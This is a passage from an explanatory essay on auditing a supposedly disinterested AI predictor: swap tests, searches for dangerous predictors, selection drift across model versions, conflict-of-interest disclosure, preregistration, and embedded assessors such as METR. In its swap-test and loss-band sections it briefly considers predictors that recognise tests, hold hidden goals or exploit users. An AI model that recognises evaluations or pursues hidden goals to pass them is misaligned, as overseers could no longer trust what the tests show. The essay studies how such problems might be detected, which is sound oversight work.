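The word "higher" in the prompt might raise the answer whoever benefits, and more runs wouldn't rule this out. Testers should repeat the test with a contract for an unrelated company's predictor. If the gap in that test is 0.05, only 0.01 of the original gap could be due to self-interest.

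Testers also need many questions, because any single question may be unusual. If the average gap over 50 questions is 0.06 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.10. Before testing, they should fix the number of runs and the smallest gap that matters, for the same reasons that researchers preregister a trial.

A general skew in a model's probabilities toward good or bad outcomes largely cancels out in a swap test, because the event is the same in both versions. *OptimismBench* (2026) found such a skew in all 16 models, toward good outcomes in 14 and toward bad ones in two. The skew disappeared when the scenario included the probability, which suggests that a swap test should use questions where the predictor has to work the probability out.

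A clear gap that survives these controls would refute the claim that the predictor is disinterested, although it wouldn't show whether a goal or imitation caused the gap. Finding no gap would be much weaker evidence. The predictor might recognise the test, or have a goal unrelated to contracts. For example, a predictor whose goal was to make this company look unprofitable would lower both answers equally. The gap could also be too small to see, since detecting a gap of 0.01 with 80 percent power would take about 1,600 runs of each version.

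### Searching loss bands for dangerous predictors

Unlike a swap test, which examines one finished predictor, LawZero's falsification protocol examines the process that produces predictors. Testers would search both untrained and trained networks across the loss bands described earlier, especially the bands where trained predictors usually end up.

Comparing trained and untrained networks in a band would show whether training makes dangerous predictors more common. If testers found 2 dangerous predictors among 1,000 untrained networks and 40 among 1,000 trained ones, training would have raised the share about twentyfold. The theorem's factor C would then have to be at least about 20, so a safety case that assumed a factor of 2 would fail.

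Finding no dangerous predictors would prove much less. If testers examined 200 trained predictors and found none dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If their search detected only half of the dangerous ones, the upper limit would be about 3 percent. Bengio and colleagues say developers would also need structural arguments or carefully calibrated sampling to certify that dangerous predictors are rare. They suggest *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to training, as one way to explore the networks in a band.

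Testers would also struggle to recognise a dangerous predictor, because the definition uses the exact Bayesian posterior to measure the added risk of harm, and nobody can calculate that posterior for a realistic model. They would have to use a simulated world small enough to calculate it exactly, or a substitute such as a swap test. Training many small predictors would also take much less compute. But the news recommenders exploited their readers only once they were fairly accurate, so even if tests found no danger in small predictors, large ones might still be dangerous.

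### Failed and successful replications

When another team repeats one of these tests, the meaning of the result depends on whether the original claim was that a model is biased or that it is disinterested. Qwen 2.5 7B's apparent self-preference on reading questions disappeared under Roytburg and colleagues' stricter test, so the earlier measure had probably counted the difficulty of the questions as bias. This failed replication doesn't show that Qwen is disinterested, only that this test found no favouritism toward its own answers. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller bias remained under the same test, which is good evidence that it was not disinterested on that task.

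A failed replication is more informative about a claim of disinterest than a successful one. Suppose a company reports no gap in its swap test, but an outside team using the same predictor and proper controls repeatedly finds a gap of 0.06. The company's claim is then wrong, at least for that kind of question. If the outside team also finds no gap, its result adds more support if it used new questions and different stakes, which could have exposed a gap that the company's test missed. Repeating the company's own questions mainly makes the estimate more precise and can miss the same problems.

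## The interests of the developers who build and select the predictor

A company that runs a swap test on its own predictor has a stake in finding no gap, because it wants to sell the predictor or use it to win approval for other products. Its developers also choose the predictor's data, its training and the version that people use, so even a predictor with no goals of its own could end up giving answers that suit them.

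Conflict-of-interest rules and the other scientific safeguards were written for people, so they apply directly to developers. But they mostly address people who favour a result, knowingly or not, and bad answers can also spread through an organisation in which nobody favours them.

### How poor methods spread among honest laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a power W, its chance of confirming a true hypothesis, and an effort e from 1 to 100, which stands for the care it takes. Its false positive rate is

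W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

The simulation starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the usual 5 percent false positive rate. Care takes time, so a laboratory with effort e has a 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e chance of starting a study in any round. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

The table applies these formulas to laboratories with a power of 0.8 that test only new hypotheses.

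| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. After each round, the oldest of ten randomly drawn laboratories closes. The laboratory with the most publication credit among another random ten founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small random changes.

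When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power at 0.8 and let effort vary among simulated laboratories, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. Laboratories that happened to be a little less careful published more and had more successors, so effort fell even though no laboratory lowered its standards to get ahead.

Replication did not stop the decline in effort. In one set of runs, a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a paper whenever another laboratory failed to repeat its result. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. There were always some careless laboratories that escaped a failed replication, and these had the most credit and the most successors. Hull expected ambition to make scientists check one another, but in this model the checking did not offset the rewards for output.

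Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, tested the model by having a programmer rewrite it from the published description without seeing the original code. The new version reproduced the main results, including the runs in which half of all studies were replications. It also exposed a coding error in the runs where laboratories could change how often they replicated. With the error fixed, replications temporarily rose to nearly 100 percent of studies because journals accepted all of them, but laboratories put less and less effort into them. Once effort was low enough, careless new research brought greater rewards than replication, and replication declined again.

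The simulation shows only that selection could produce bad science. For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath use 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists kept asking for larger studies. That fits the model, but it would also fit a field in which large studies were too expensive.

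### Ten equally accurate predictors

Selection of this kind requires that versions differ, that the differences affect which versions survive, and that later versions inherit traits from the survivors. Successive versions of an AI model can meet all three conditions, because developers train several candidates, keep the one that does best with users, buyers or officials, and build the next candidates from it.

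Suppose a company trains ten predictors that make equally small errors on past cases. It asks each to estimate the risk that the company's new AI agent will cause a serious accident within ten years. None of those cases includes such an accident, so nobody can tell which estimate is best. The data support an estimate of about 20 percent, and the ten estimates vary around it by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

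The company tries all ten versions and keeps the most reassuring one, because it draws the fewest complaints. Its answer, the lowest of the ten, is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, below the mean. The company then makes ten variations of this version, whose answers scatter around its answer in the same way, and again keeps the most reassuring one.

| Round | Average answer if the company keeps the most reassuring version | Average answer if it chooses at random |
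|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 20% |

If officials allow the agent only when the predicted risk is below 10 percent, they will allow it based on the fourth predictor's estimate. All the candidate predictors may still predict past cases equally well, and no training run rewarded them for reassuring people. An auditor who examined only the code for the fourth training run would find nothing wrong.

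The drift occurs only if each round's candidates inherit bias from earlier rounds. If the company trained every candidate from scratch with the same data and settings, each round would start again from 20 percent and the chosen answer would stay near 17 percent. Scientist AI's predictor is meant to start from random weights, which removes one way of passing on a bias. But developers would still carry over the dataset, the rules for labelling it and the training settings, and any of these could preserve a bias toward reassuring answers.

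This resembles the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, except that people do the copying and it takes months instead of minutes. It may be harder to notice because no single program contains the selection rule.

### What the rules for Scientist AI cover

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training so that outcomes after release must not shape "the selection of future Predictors". Their more detailed requirement applies within a single training process, so a developer could follow it in every run and still violate the definition between runs. Choosing the most reassuring version before anyone outside has seen it would also violate the requirement, which forbids selection even for consequences that developers merely predict or desire.

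Events after release may still enter later datasets as ordinary records. If an official praises the forecast of 16.9 percent, developers may record the praise, which adds to the evidence available to every candidate. They must not keep a version because of the praise, since that would let it affect which candidate is kept.

The boundary is harder to maintain when developers decide which records to add. A company could prepare ten versions of its dataset that differ in which accident reports count as facts, train a predictor on each, and keep the version whose predictor customers like. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has built the data to produce a particular effect, which they consider difficult to do on purpose and "very unlikely to happen by accident". Smaldino and McElreath's model gives reason to doubt the second claim, because repeated selection can produce an effect that looks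 designed without anyone intending it.

A strict ban also raises a question about harmful predictors, because a company that withdraws one after a disaster is responding to consequences, and nobody would want it to do otherwise. The company could stay within the rules by withdrawing the predictor, recording what happened, and openly changing the guardrail's threshold. It should not then release several replacements to the public and keep the one that causes the least trouble.

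Choosing at random avoids much of the problem. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, added research grants to the earlier model. In one version, funders excluded laboratories whose false positive rate exceeded a limit, then chose among the rest by lottery. This reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results and improved peer review.

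A developer could likewise set a limit on error, measured on fixed data, and choose by lottery among the predictors that meet it. In the example above, the answer would still drift randomly, with a standard deviation of 4 points after four rounds, but the chance of it falling below 10 percent would be under 1 percent. The simulated funders know each laboratory's true false positive rate, whereas developers cannot measure a predictor's error on accidents that have not happened yet.

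### Where a developer's interest can enter

Choosing among finished predictors is one of several decisions that could favour a developer. The table lists the main ones, with a possible scientific safeguard for each.

| Decision | How it could favour the developer | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Leave out or downgrade reports of the company's own accidents | Publish the inclusion and labelling rules before applying them |
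| Prior | Prefer assumptions under which its products look safe | Let critics train a predictor with a different prior |
| Checkpoint or version | Keep the one that customers like | Fix the criterion in advance and list every discarded version |
| Named harms | Omit harms for which the company might be liable | Give the decision to people with no financial interest |
| Thresholds | Set them high, so that the guardrail blocks fewer sales | Give the decision to people with no financial interest |
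| Published tests | Report only the tests that went well | Register every test before running it |

The thresholds need particular care because they also affect how safe the design appears on paper. In Bengio and colleagues' theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if it adds more risk than A_safe allows. A stricter limit usually classes more predictors as dangerous, which makes it harder to show that dangerous ones are rare. A company that set A_safe itself could therefore strengthen its safety case by tolerating more harm.

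The list of harms can conflict with the company's interests even more directly. One harm Bengio and colleagues suggest is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond some limit. The company that deploys the predictor could be that actor, in which case it would be deciding how much power it may have before its own guardrail is triggered.

A government employee with shares in a drug company would have to stay out of a comparable decision about that company. The same rule could exclude nearly everyone who understands a new predictor well, because they may work for its developer or own part of it. Disclosure is a less restrictive alternative that lets these people decide as long as they declare their interest.

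### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure is supposed to help because people who know about an interest can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and made their own guess.

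Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 a jar. Some advisers were also paid for their estimator's accuracy. The others earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Some reports from these conflicted advisers disclosed the arrangement to the estimator in large bold type just below the suggestion, and the rest did not mention it. The advisers also privately recorded their own estimates of each jar's value.

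| | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, while the advice itself rose by $4. They made larger errors and earned less, though the difference in earnings was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052).

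Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount their suggestions, and perhaps also because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were further off. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that used house prices, which its 261 participants could judge better. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed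 it $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but the advisers had again become more biased.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure may also make bad advice harder to refuse. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The burden of disclosure*, 2013) found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because refusing seemed to deny advisers what they had admitted wanting.

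Other results are more favourable to disclosure. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. More of them avoided one when they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect because advisers wanted to announce that they had no conflict. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put the client first.

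Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable laboratory results on disclosure apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. A physician with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the biased advice, and the patient has no way to tell how biased it is.

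AI developers are probably closer to that physician than to a deliberate liar. The company in the earlier example could truthfully announce that it profits when its predictor reports low risks. A reader of the 7.7 percent forecast would then have reason to be suspicious but would not know that the data supported 20 percent. A list of all the candidate predictors and their answers would help the reader far more than a disclosure of the company's interest.

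Requiring people to disclose financial interests is most promising as a way to discourage them from having those interests. It gives outsiders who assess the predictor a reason to refuse shares or consulting work, but the company can't avoid profiting from its own predictor.

### Registering tests of AI systems

Preregistration creates records like a full list of candidates and tests, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI publication venues do not require it. They argue that when officials can't tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, companies that know more than their regulators can gain control over their own regulation.

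Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much a researcher's choices can affect a result. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, in a simulation covering 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and method of analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even report that three models from different companies all showed the effect, which would sound like a careful check, although most of the other combinations gave different results.

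Running another version of an experiment can take seconds and cost pennies with an AI agent, while with human subjects it means recruiting more people. Researchers using Vaccaro's template therefore register the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it, and they report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. That number is the most important item for a company's safety tests, because a company could try fifteen versions of a swap test, register the one with no gap, and then follow its plan exactly.

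*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies in which researchers give AI to randomly chosen people and measure how it affects their performance. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They set a significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about cause and effect, instead of the usual 5 percent. They also cover problems that drug trials don't have, such as a company updating the model during the study. A developer that wants to claim its predictor helps officials make better decisions needs a trial like this, because accuracy on past cases can't show this.

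Developers can ignore these proposals. Even if a company registers its plan, only someone inside the company could see whether it had privately run a test beforehand.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In early 2026, outside assessors mainly reviewed what companies gave them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing further that mattered to its conclusions.

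Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work at the company, using company laptops and much the same tools as its own risk staff. METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but not reveal what was removed.

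This kind of access could reveal how a company chose among versions of a predictor, which an outsider with only the finished version can't see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow the decisions about how to build them. An assessor could therefore ask which candidates the company discarded, and why. But access alone would not be enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

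### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A month before Anthropic announced the October terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded without qualification that METR was not. Gyges cited METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. The October terms protect METR's right to publish, but they can't remove its staff's social ties.

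Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when they trust the technology. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Accounting firms once had a similar conflict of interest. Cain notes that by 2000 many of them earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. He also notes that Enron's auditor failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars.

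The data monitoring committees that oversee many large drug trials are a useful comparison. They are small groups of outside experts who see the results for each treatment while the trial is still running. Members are not supposed to have a significant financial interest in the outcome or work as investigators on the trial. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment does harm, often under rules it agreed with the sponsor beforehand. The sponsor's staff normally don't see these results until the trial ends.

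METR is freer than a monitoring committee in one respect, because such a committee usually advises the sponsor in confidence. But the reported terms concern what METR may see and publish, and a published warning is weaker than a stopping rule the company has already accepted. AI companies also know their own test results throughout, so they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. A closer counterpart to a monitoring committee would hold back some of the tests, see the results before the company does and apply a release threshold fixed in advance.

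Sponsors usually appoint and pay their monitoring committees, so payment alone doesn't make assessors useless. The greater risk is that a company would keep renewing its agreements with the most reassuring of several honest assessors. It would then be selecting assessors the way it might select predictors, and their reports would become milder without anyone lying. A public body could prevent this by choosing assessors at random from those that meet a published standard and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.
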